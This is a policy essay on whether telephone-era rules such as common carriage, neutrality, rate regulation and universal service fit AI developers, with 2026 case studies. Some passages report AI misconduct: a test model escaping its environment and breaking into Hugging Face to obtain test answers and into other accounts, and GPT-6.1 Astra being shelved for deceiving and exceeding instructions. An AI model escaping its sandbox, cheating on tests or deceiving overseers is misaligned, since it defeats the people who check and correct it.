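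Many people feared that breaking up the Bell System would harm research. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares technical fields in which Bell had been active with closely related fields in which it had not. The number of patents by American inventors followed similar trends in both groups until 1982. From then until 1990, the Bell fields produced 19% more patents a year than the comparison predicted, or about 1,065 extra. The estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, from 7% to 31%.

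Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how many patents the Bell System would have filed if it had not been broken up, using a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, whose combined patenting had closely tracked Bell's before 1982. Bell's successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a drop of 24%. But a similar comparison suggests that they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked among the most-cited tenth in their field.

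This is good evidence that the breakup increased invention in telecommunications as a whole, but weaker evidence that Bell Labs escaped harm. Patents are a poor measure of basic science. Nobody could have patented information theory, for example. Eight years of patent data also cannot show what the country lost by ending an arrangement that had let scientists work on a problem for twenty years. Watzinger and Schnitzer point out that work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 won four Nobel Prizes, but much of that research began under the old monopoly. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bell Labs*, the local companies' research money went to a new laboratory of their own after the breakup, which left Bell Labs dependent on Western Electric.

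### Compulsory sharing of networks

The breakup left each regional company with a local monopoly. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress opened local service to competition throughout the country and required the established companies to rent parts of their networks to competitors. For example, a new company could rent the wire from the exchange to a customer's house and connect its own equipment, instead of digging up the street to lay a new wire. Once a regional company had opened its network, it could sell long-distance service to its own customers.

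Setting the rent for shared networks was the hardest part. If the rent is too high, nobody enters the market, but if it is too low, competitors have no reason to build their own networks and owners have little reason to improve networks that others can use cheaply. The FCC based the rent on what an efficient new network would cost, which was often less than the owners had spent. The owners fought the rules in court for years, and in the early 2000s the FCC dropped many of the sharing requirements, especially for new fibre-optic lines.

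In the essay collection *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, 2026), people who took part in these disputes still disagree about the result. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC at the time, considers the sharing and pricing rules necessary for competition. Jamison and Adam Thierer call them the least successful part of the law, because they produced lawsuits and complexity while technology was making the old markets obsolete. Most of the lasting competition did come from cable and mobile companies, which had their own networks.

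That record supports the critics, but only for the United States. France kept its sharing rules longer, and companies such as Free used rented lines to win millions of broadband customers before building their own networks. Compulsory sharing seems to work when a regulator can settle the price and keep it stable long enough for competitors to grow.

### Universal service

Universal service means making telephone service available to everyone at an affordable price, including people who are expensive to reach. Vail used the word "universal" mainly for a single system in which any subscriber could call any other. Some historians regard the later meaning as an excuse that AT&T invented in the 1960s to defend its monopoly. Janson and Yoo trace it instead to Burleson, who wanted telephones to reach the whole country as the post did. The market did not provide universal service on its own. The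 University of Michigan's Ford School reports that 39% of American farms had a telephone in 1920, but only 25% did during the Depression.

A monopoly can pay for universal service by charging some customers more than it costs to serve them. If a city line costs $20 a month to provide and a farm line costs $80, a company with nine city customers for every farm breaks even by charging everyone $26. But a competitor that serves only the city can charge $22 and take those customers away. The monopoly would then have to raise the farmers' price towards $80 or lose money. Opening the market therefore required another way to fund universal service.

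The 1996 Act moved the subsidy into an explicit fund, the Universal Service Fund, which spends the money on rural networks, poor households, schools, libraries and rural health care. Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international services into the fund, and usually add it to customers' bills. The percentage has risen because people have moved to services that do not contribute, and by 2025 it was more than a third.

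Opponents argued that Congress had unlawfully let the FCC, and the private non-profit company that administers the fund, decide how much to tax people. A federal appeals court agreed in 2024, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in June 2025. It held that Congress had set adequate limits by allowing the FCC to collect only what was sufficient for purposes described in the law, and that the private administrator only advised the FCC, which made the final decisions. The fund can continue, but its source of revenue is still shrinking. A group of senators and representatives, co-led by Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska, is working on changes.

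## Applying telecommunications rules to AI developers

A start-up that builds a coding assistant on another company's AI model depends on a supplier that also sells a competing product, much as long-distance companies did when they needed AT&T's local lines. Several American scholars and former officials therefore want Congress to impose some of a telephone company's duties on AI developers. In Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, Matt Huber and Holly Buck suggest that the largest systems could be "forced to provide reasonable rates and access".

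The comparison between AI developers and telecommunications companies relies on two similarities. Companies in both industries spend enormous sums before they serve a single customer, so few can survive, and other businesses cannot easily do without what those few sell. The case for price regulation depends on both similarities, because competition would otherwise keep prices down, while the case for banning discrimination between customers depends only on the second, since a common carrier need not be a monopoly.

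### Whether AI models are a natural monopoly

In a 2022 article, *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued that machine learning fits even a narrow economic definition of a natural monopoly. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, saw a tendency toward natural monopoly in the most capable foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their own products. They give their reasons in a Brookings edition of the paper. Training a model is expensive but each extra use costs very little, and one company can make models for several purposes more cheaply than several companies can. Talent, data and compute are also scarce. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, cite both works and a 2024 RAND report on the same question for the view that the market has features of a natural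 monopoly.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that OpenAI received half of what businesses spent on access to AI models at the end of 2023, and that in 2025 Anthropic received 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. AT&T, by contrast, kept about 80% or more of the American telephone business for half a century.

One reason for the difference is that serving AI customers has turned out to be expensive. An extra telephone call costs almost nothing, but an AI agent may occupy chips for hours. High fixed costs also do not always lead to monopoly. Lawrence notes that three large mobile networks compete across the United States, although each had to spend billions on its own equipment.

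In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra saw one model, OpenAI's GPT-4, with a large lead, but by November 2024 they saw fierce competition. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, they argue that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers, but that the market's growth offsets this. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on models, developers keep $40 billion after paying to run them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year in research. The market can then support four developers. If research costs triple while the other two figures double, it can support only two.

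Ramzanali and Rajan also describe how one developer could gain a permanent lead. A laboratory with better models can use them to build its next model faster, so its lead would keep growing. If that happens, the case for treating that laboratory as a monopoly will be much stronger than it is now. They add that even a series of brief monopolies could do harm, because a few months in the lead is long enough for a developer to put a start-up that depends on it out of business.

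The natural monopoly argument fits the suppliers of AI developers better than the developers themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) report in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for AI chips, and that three companies dominated the cloud market. They would apply the tools of utility law to each layer of the industry, from chips to applications. They prefer rules set in advance because antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time.

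### The neutrality proposal

Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Akhil Rajan, a law and doctoral student at Yale, propose a neutrality rule that would ban a platform from favouring some customers, or its own products, over similar ones. They adapted the wording from the Communications Act of 1934.

The draft law would bar a model provider from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers. The ban would cover prices, discounts, speed, reliability, usage limits and access to model versions. It would apply equally when the favoured customer belongs to the provider, has invested in it, has received investment from it or is its partner. For example, OpenAI's investment fund owns part of Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI could not give Harvey faster service than it gives Harvey's competitors.

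A provider also could not:

- bundle a model with a product the customer does not need in order to use it;
- give affiliates priority when computing power is short;
- charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once;
- use confidential information from a customer's app to compete with that app.

Providers would have to publish their prices, their reasons for refusing service and their policies on service quality. Under the last requirement, Anthropic would have had to disclose its short-lived policy of silently giving worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor.

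Providers could still charge more for faster service, as long as similar customers got the same offer. They could refuse companies controlled by foreign adversaries or named on government sanctions and security lists, and comply with court orders. Ramzanali and Rajan also intend to let providers refuse service to prevent fraud, crime and security threats, but their clause, read literally, instead relieves providers of any duty to guard against misuse. A court would probably permit such refusals anyway, since only "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination is illegal.

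The definition of who must comply is more troublesome. It includes anyone who offers a foundation model across state or national borders, and anyone who controls such a provider, with no minimum size. The definition of a foundation model is also so broad that an ordinary spam filter would qualify. Ramzanali and Rajan mainly worry about companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a revenue threshold like the one in the Sanders bill would fit their purpose better.

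They leave open whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the FCC or a new agency would enforce the law, perhaps with help from state attorneys general and private lawsuits. The FTC could try to write a similar rule under its existing powers, but they expect that to end in court, as the FCC's net neutrality rules did.

### Windsurf

Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose software writes and reviews computer code. By April 2025 it was earning $100 million a year, and many of its users relied on Anthropic's Claude. In early May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf under five days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude. Some frustrated users left for competing products.

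Anthropic said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, was more candid at a conference that week, saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant, Claude Code, which gave it a second reason to welcome Windsurf's difficulties.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other staff and to license its technology, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained. In January 2026 Anthropic went further and restricted access to Claude for a customer's customer, Elon Musk's xAI, which used the model through Cursor, another coding tool.

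Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have protected Windsurf, but that depends on what "similarly situated" means. Anthropic could argue that a company about to join OpenAI, its main competitor, differs from an independent one because OpenAI might study Claude's answers to improve its own models. A judge would have had to decide whether that fear was reasonable, probably long after Windsurf's users had left. The draft rule does not require a provider to continue service during a dispute, and it would work better if it did.

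The case shows that a developer can badly damage a customer at short notice, but not that the customer has no alternative supplier. A household that lost its telephone line in 1970 could not switch to another company, whereas by November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models from several developers, including Claude again.

### Serving all comers

A neutrality rule lets a developer refuse a use as long as it refuses it to everyone in the same position. A full duty to serve would require the developer to accept any lawful customer who paid. This duty caused few problems for telephone companies, because they only carried what their customers said.

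A key difference between the two industries, according to Lawrence, is that a telephone network passively transmits content, while a model produces it. A telephone company only carries the call when a caller describes how to make a poison, but an AI developer's product may itself supply the recipe when a user asks for it. People want telephone companies not to listen to calls, but they increasingly want AI developers to notice what users are doing and sometimes to stop them.

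Exceptions for illegal conduct cover only part of this. Asking how a virus evades the immune system is legal, and most people who ask are students or scientists. A developer that wants to answer only known researchers must treat customers unequally based on incomplete information. OpenAI did something similar in 2026 when it first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. A company left off the list could have complained under a neutrality law, and even more easily under a duty to serve. The ban on unequal access to new versions might also stop a developer from trying a model in its own products before selling it to others, which is one of the more cautious ways to release a model.

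Lawrence is more optimistic about combining open access with security. American mobile companies answer thousands of law enforcement requests every day, under detailed laws on what investigators may ask for and when they need a judge's permission. Competition among networks has not prevented this. But the police usually ask a telephone company about a suspect they have already identified. An AI developer would often have to identify the suspect itself, and it cannot do so once someone has downloaded a model's weights.

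### A regulated return on a model

The formula for telephone prices covered a company's costs plus a set return on its investment. It worked because equipment lasted a long time. Lawrence notes that telephone networks get a major upgrade once or twice a decade, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years.

Suppose a company invests $10 billion and the regulator permits an 8% return. Leaving aside running costs and taxes, customers would owe the following in the first year:

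| | Telephone network lasting 20 years | Model lasting two years | Model lasting one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of value (depreciation) | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Permitted return | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Total | $1.3 billion | $5.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Return as a share of the total | 62% | 14% | 7% |

The regulator's main decision has always been what return to permit. Halving that return would cut the charge to telephone customers by 31%, but would cut the charge for an AI model expected to last one year by less than 4%. The charge for an AI model would depend almost entirely on how long the regulator expected the model to last, which nobody can predict well.

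AT&T could recover its costs slowly because its customers could not leave. An AI developer would have more difficulty. If the regulator assumes a model will last two years and a competitor's model makes it worthless after one, the developer still has $5 billion to recover, more than six years of its permitted return. The regulator could let it add the loss to the price of its next model, but customers would then switch to a competitor with no such loss to recover. If the regulator refused, investors would demand a much higher return next time.

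AI developers would also have the telephone companies' incentive to overinvest. If capital cost 6% a year and the permitted return were 8%, every $10 billion training run would earn the owners an extra $200 million a year, even if a smaller run would have been good enough. This is a serious concern for anyone worried about a race to train larger models.

There is currently little monopoly profit to regulate, since Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Telecommunications rules would be easier to apply to data centres, because their buildings and power lines last for decades and even AI chips last about four years.

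### Separating models from applications

Congress could forbid a developer to compete with its customers, instead of policing how it treats its competitors. The breakup of AT&T followed this logic. An equivalent order might let Anthropic sell access to Claude but make it give up Claude Code. Under such an order, Anthropic would have had less reason to mind who owned Windsurf, although it would still have competed with OpenAI's models.

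Jamison's account of the telephone version is discouraging. The court order barred the regional companies from long-distance service, manufacturing and "information services" unless a judge made an exception. The companies filed thousands of requests, and each needed a Justice Department review and a ruling, so the court was slow to regulate an industry that was changing quickly.

The boundary would be even harder to define in AI. A telephone is a separate object from the wire, but a model that can plan a task, write code and test it already does most of what a coding assistant does. Each new model would take over work that somebody had been selling as an application, and the developer would need permission to release the model. Separation would also end the subscription income that helps pay for research, so developers would probably charge their remaining customers more.

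### Universal access

Subsidised access is easier to apply to AI than the other telephone rules, because it does not require a regulator to work out a fair price or decide who counts as a competitor. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997, proposes AI programmes modelled on the E-Rate, which the 1996 Telecommunications Act created to connect schools and libraries to the internet. The FCC funded the E-Rate through a charge on telephone bills, so it never needed an annual vote in Congress, and schools had to pay part of the cost. More than 90% of American classrooms had internet access within a few years. Hundt estimates total federal and state spending over three decades at about $200 billion.

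A 5% levy on Anthropic's revenue alone would raise $3.4 billion a year, based on the company's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. That is about half of the E-Rate's average annual cost, according to Hundt's figure.

Rural telephone service needed a subsidy because long wires cost more, but an AI model costs the same to run wherever the user lives. Rural schools may still lack a good connection, since fibre-optic lines pass only 60% of American homes, according to *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026). A subsidy for AI would also increase the leading developers' sales unless schools could spend it on a public or freely downloadable model. If customers moved to free models, the levy would raise less and less money.

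### Three readings of the 1996 Act

The Telecommunications Act turned 30 in February 2026, and people who had worked on telephone policy used the anniversary to argue about AI. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 net neutrality rules, wrote *Governing the AI transition* (2026) for Brookings. He credits Congress with focusing on who controlled the bottlenecks instead of trying to predict the technology. For AI, he wants an expert agency to first guarantee fair access to compute, models and the channels through which applications reach users, and then oversee safety, civil rights and consumer protection.

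Wheeler expects models to become cheap and interchangeable, but argues that access rules will still be needed because developers will seek their profits in applications and use their models to keep competitors out. That is plausible, and Windsurf is an early example. His claim that safety oversight is impossible without open access is much less convincing. Inspectors can examine a model that customers aren't allowed to buy, and for the most dangerous models that may be the right arrangement. These models should be tested before a fair market is established.

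Hundt wants a bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Commission and cites the FCC of the 1990s as proof that such a body can work. He is judging his own record, but he admits failures, including the dominance of a few social media companies. He is more cautious than Wheeler about regulating bottlenecks, and advises the government to watch for companies that block competition but not to intervene prematurely, for instance over access to data centres.

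Jamison fears that such a commission would write rules around today's products and then hold the industry to them. He sees this in the 1996 Act, which set rules for competition between local and long-distance companies shortly before the distinction disappeared. He would not divide AI into regulatory categories by type of model, use or industry. In the same collection, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute counts 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes in just three of the FCC's orders on network sharing. A law against "unreasonable" discrimination by AI developers could easily lead to rules just as long.

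Mobile telephones are Jamison's best example of what happens when regulators stay away, but by Hundt's account the FCC did regulate the industry. It did not set retail prices, but it limited how much radio spectrum one company could buy, so that every area had at least five competitors. It also set a very low price, about a tenth of a cent per minute, for connecting mobile calls to ordinary telephones. The FCC also let internet providers use local telephone lines without paying the telephone companies extra, and as many as 5,000 small providers started up. These simple access rules seem to have worked much better than the elaborate rules on sharing networks. This is a reason to prefer a short neutrality law for AI to anything like full utility regulation.

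### The July 2026 hearing

On July 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI and telecommunications. Its chair, Senator Deb Fischer, said the hearing was not meant as "a referendum on the merits of artificial intelligence", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Fischer Leads Hearing on AI in Communications Networks* (2026). Three of the four witnesses, from Cisco, a telephone industry association and Nebraska's utility commission, talked mostly about cables. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Panel Hears Permitting Reform, Fiber Critical to Supporting AI Growth* (2026) reports that Cisco expected network traffic to rise by 209% in three years and the industry association asked for faster building permits.

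Ramzanali was the fourth witness and the only one to argue that AI developers should have the same duties as telephone companies. He traced such duties to the Middle Ages and their use in telecommunications to 1846. That year, Samuel Morse's telegraph company promised in its bylaws to serve customers in the order they arrived, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station". Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1879 by adding the words "or telephone". Ramzanali conceded that these precedents are "far from perfect analogs".

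When Senator Maria Cantwell asked him about biological weapons and cyberattacks, he proposed different remedies. In *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (Cantwell, 2026), he called for testing before release with help from government biologists and nuclear experts, and said that voluntary self-certification was inadequate to the danger. In his written testimony, he asked for compulsory tests without a ban on models whose weights anyone can download. He suggested the International Telecommunication Union as a precedent for international rules, but Cantwell preferred to look at agreements against the spread of weapons. Her comparison is probably closer, because countries cooperate on telecommunications mainly to make their networks connect.

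People at the hearing had in mind an incident from earlier that month, when OpenAI was testing a model with deliberately weakened safeguards. The model got out of its closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. It also broke into at least four other organisations' accounts.

No telecommunications rule would have applied to that test. OpenAI was not selling the model, so it had no customers to treat equally and no price for a regulator to limit. A developer could obey every rule on access and price while using its strongest models internally to design their successors. AT&T's regulators likewise approved its telephone charges for decades while its managers decided what Bell Labs would study.

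## Four decisions, and who would make them under each model

In 2026, developers and governments dealt with four problems that any steward of frontier research would also face. Anthropic had a model that was too dangerous to sell to everyone. OpenAI finished a model that failed its safety tests. The Pentagon wanted to use AI in ways its supplier refused to allow. Models that anyone can download stayed only months behind the ones that companies restrict.

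### A model too dangerous for general release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers got similar tools. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. By June the partners had found more than 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations if they met its security conditions.

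Anthropic chose who got access to Claude Mythos Preview. It gave priority to companies that the internet depends on and to maintainers of open-source software, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Organisations left off the list had no outside body to appeal to. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do such work.

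A strict duty to serve every customer who can pay would have forbidden this arrangement, since Anthropic set a price for the model and turned some of those customers away. A criminal group hiding behind an ordinary-looking company would have had the same right to buy access as JPMorganChase. Such a duty needs a safety exception, and somebody other than the developer should probably define it. AT&T also cited safety when it kept rivals' devices off its lines, until the FCC replaced AT&T's judgement with published technical standards. An AI regulator could publish the conditions for access and hear complaints from organisations that a developer turned away.

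The neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan propose would be easier to reconcile with a limited release, because it requires equal treatment only for similar customers. Project Glasswing would still raise awkward questions under it, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and both got the model before their smaller competitors. Anthropic had a good reason to include them, since a huge number of people rely on their software. But a start-up that sells security software could fairly ask whether Anthropic had excluded it because it was risky or merely because it was small. Anthropic has since moved closer to a general rule. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it invites security teams and life scientists to apply through verification programmes, although it still judges the applications itself.

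The US government's intervention that June gives some idea of how a public steward might choose. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute and through a fair, transparent process. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that when the government began to ease the restrictions, it first restored Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, whereas Anthropic had been extending access to organisations in more than fifteen countries.

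This is only one episode, but a national laboratory would probably also favour its own country's organisations, even though a hospital in Brazil runs much of the same software as one in Ohio. A government laboratory would have a further conflict of interest. American agencies already keep some of the software flaws they discover for spying instead of telling the manufacturers, and a model like Mythos would give them thousands more.

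### A finished model that fails its safety tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). It was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Mowshowitz recorded the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

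OpenAI made this decision using its own tests. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Under the 2025 version, an internal group of safety experts makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can also halt a release, but it doesn't need to if the leaders already have.

The decision counts against the view that investor-owned developers always rush, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI had a model only a few weeks old to sell in the meantime. A much harder test would be a model that obeyed its users perfectly, earned a lot of money and could help someone make a pathogen. OpenAI's conduct in August is more encouraging because it delayed research as well as a product. eWeek's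 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, while it improved its safeguards.

In an international consortium, the decision to release a model would depend largely on how the members settle disagreements. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States could alone approve the release of a model that had failed its tests, unless the treaty classed every release as a major decision. The plan to split the encrypted weights among the founders might let any four of them block the release in practice. A treaty intended to prevent unsafe releases should require a larger majority to approve a release than to block one.

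The duty to stop and report in American policy on dangerous pathogen research suits this case better than most alternatives. Under an equivalent rule for AI, researchers who discovered that a model was deceiving them would have to stop work and report the finding to their funding agency. The agency would then consult experts with no stake in the work and decide whether it could continue.

Under US telecommunications law, most devices that emit radio signals must meet limits on interference before anyone can sell them. Congress could require a similar test for AI, as Amodei and Hassabis propose in different ways, but engineers can measure radio interference far more reliably than anyone can measure deception. A standards body could help define the test, but it could not make OpenAI take it or act on the result.

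### A use the developer refuses

At the start of 2026 Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company drop both limits and allow its products to be used for "any lawful purpose", according to Fortune (2026). If it refused, he said, he would cancel the contract and label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which would keep its products out of military work.

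Dario Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law is out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon had also threatened to force the change under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. Amodei pointed out that this threat treated Claude as essential to national security, while the other threat treated his company as a danger to it.

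Talks failed the next day, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (Axios, *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*, 2026). The Pentagon confirmed the label in a letter on March 4. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the label applied only to the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. But Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

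Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions. In August a federal judge in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

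On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, which it said exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to reconsider (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

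Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers. The contract was worth about one day of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company was also legally separate from the government, so it could sue.

A laboratory that belonged to the state would have neither advantage. Its director could object or resign, but the Pentagon and the laboratory would both answer to the president, and courts do not normally hear disputes between two parts of the executive branch. An outside contractor could decline the work, but the government could then look for another, as it did when it opened the management of Los Alamos to competition. Congress would have to set any dependable limit before anyone asked for the forbidden use.

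A non-profit that gets most of its money from one government is in a slightly better position because it could legally refuse, but it might not survive losing that funding. If five governments paid equal shares, as they might in Bengio's network, a laboratory that offended one of them would lose a fifth of its budget. This is probably the network's best feature, although it would be little help against the government of the laboratory's own country. Universities would also find refusal expensive, because they have many other federal grants to lose.

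Common carriage would have settled the dispute in the Pentagon's favour. Hegseth's demand for any lawful use closely resembles a common carrier's duty to serve, and a telephone company cannot refuse to connect the Pentagon because it dislikes a military operation. But telephone law provides some of the protection that Amodei finds missing, because it specifies when investigators need a judge's permission to listen in.

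There is a reasonable argument that a company should not have the power to refuse at all, because voters elect the president and Congress but did not elect Amodei. On this view, if the two limits are right, they belong in a statute. The argument seems persuasive for weapons, as long as elected officials really control how the military uses them. It is much less persuasive for mass surveillance, because voters must be free to oppose the officials who are watching them. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal is a poor safeguard, but it is better than none.

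### A rival outside the arrangement

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. Since January 2026, the best of these models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones in general ability, by Epoch AI's measure. Its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyberattack skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The larger figure is probably the better guide, because a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

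If the average gap in cyberattack skills held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear around October or November 2026. Anthropic's restrictions would then have given its partners about half a year to repair their software, a valuable head start that Anthropic could not extend. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that its makers had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

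An outsider that catches up can also undo the other decisions. A customer that Anthropic rejects can download a substitute. An army can do the same, and then no supplier can refuse its requests. If a developer shelves an unsafe model, someone else may publish one that is just as unsafe.

Most of the proposed stewards have no authority over such an outsider. A government can pass laws at home and restrict exports, whether or not it owns a laboratory. But the order that shut down Fable overnight would not have worked on a foreign model that people had already downloaded, because a downloaded model runs without a connection to its maker. Telecom regulators can reach some foreign companies because those companies need to connect to domestic networks. In 2021, for example, the FCC ordered the American arm of China Telecom to stop serving customers in the United States.

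An international consortium would have trade penalties and control over advanced chips as leverage, much as Intelsat had America's control over satellite launches. So far, though, export controls on chips have left Chinese developers only months behind.

Bengio's network could not stop outsiders and would rely on its defences against them. Project Glasswing gives this approach some support, since defenders with early access found thousands of flaws. But they still had to fix the flaws and persuade users to install the fixes before the attackers' tools arrived.

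### The seven models side by side

Each model comes in several versions, so the table uses one version of each: a national laboratory, the consortium in Forethought's draft treaty, a university under rules like those for dangerous pathogens, a charity that develops its own models, Bengio's network, the IETF, and a regulator that enforces a duty to serve. Every cell is marked R to show that it is reasoning from the model's rules, not evidence of how the model would perform.

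| Model | Limited release of a dangerous model | Finished model that fails its tests | Use that the state wants and the developer refuses | Outside rival that catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | R: Officials choose the users by order; those left out can only lobby | R: The director or the department decides; Congress can investigate later | R: The state decides, unless a law forbids the use | R: The laboratory has no power; its government can pass laws at home and restrict exports |
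| International consortium | R: Members decide by simple majority, so the US can decide alone; non-members have no appeal | R: The same, unless the treaty makes release a major decision | R: The US has the votes, but four founders might withhold the weights | R: Members ban frontier training at home and penalise trade with countries that refuse |
| Regulated university | R: The funding agency sets conditions; the university can decline the money | R: Researchers stop and report; the agency decides on expert advice | R: The university can refuse, but may lose other grants | R: No power over those who take no public money, unless a law requires a licence |
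| Non-profit | R: The board decides under its charitable purpose; the attorney general can intervene | R: The board decides, under the same supervision | R: The board can refuse and go to court, but may lose public money | R: No power |
| Democratic network | R: Each laboratory decides under shared standards; Bengio specifies no appeal | R: The laboratory decides under shared standards; the others can object | R: The network's rules forbid seeking military dominance; each government can withdraw its own share of the money | R: No power, but the network develops defences |
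| Internet-style standards body | R: The developer decides; the body can standardise how to report flaws | R: The developer decides; the body can define a test | R: The developer decides; the body can withhold its help, as the IETF did over wiretapping | R: No power; outsiders adopt a standard if it suits them |
| Telecom-style regulator | R: Forbidden without a safety exception; rejected customers can complain to the regulator, then to a court | R: The regulator decides, if the law requires approval before sale; the developer can sue | R: The developer must serve any lawful customer, including the state | R: Licences bind companies that operate in the country, but not a downloaded model |

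Most of these appeals are open only to a developer or a would-be customer. A company can sue a regulator that blocks its model, and a customer can complain about a refusal. Someone who believes a laboratory should have held a model back usually has no comparable right, even if the model could harm them. An attorney general can act for the public against a charity, but only over its charitable purpose. A legislature could correct this by letting outsiders challenge an approval on safety grounds before the model is released.
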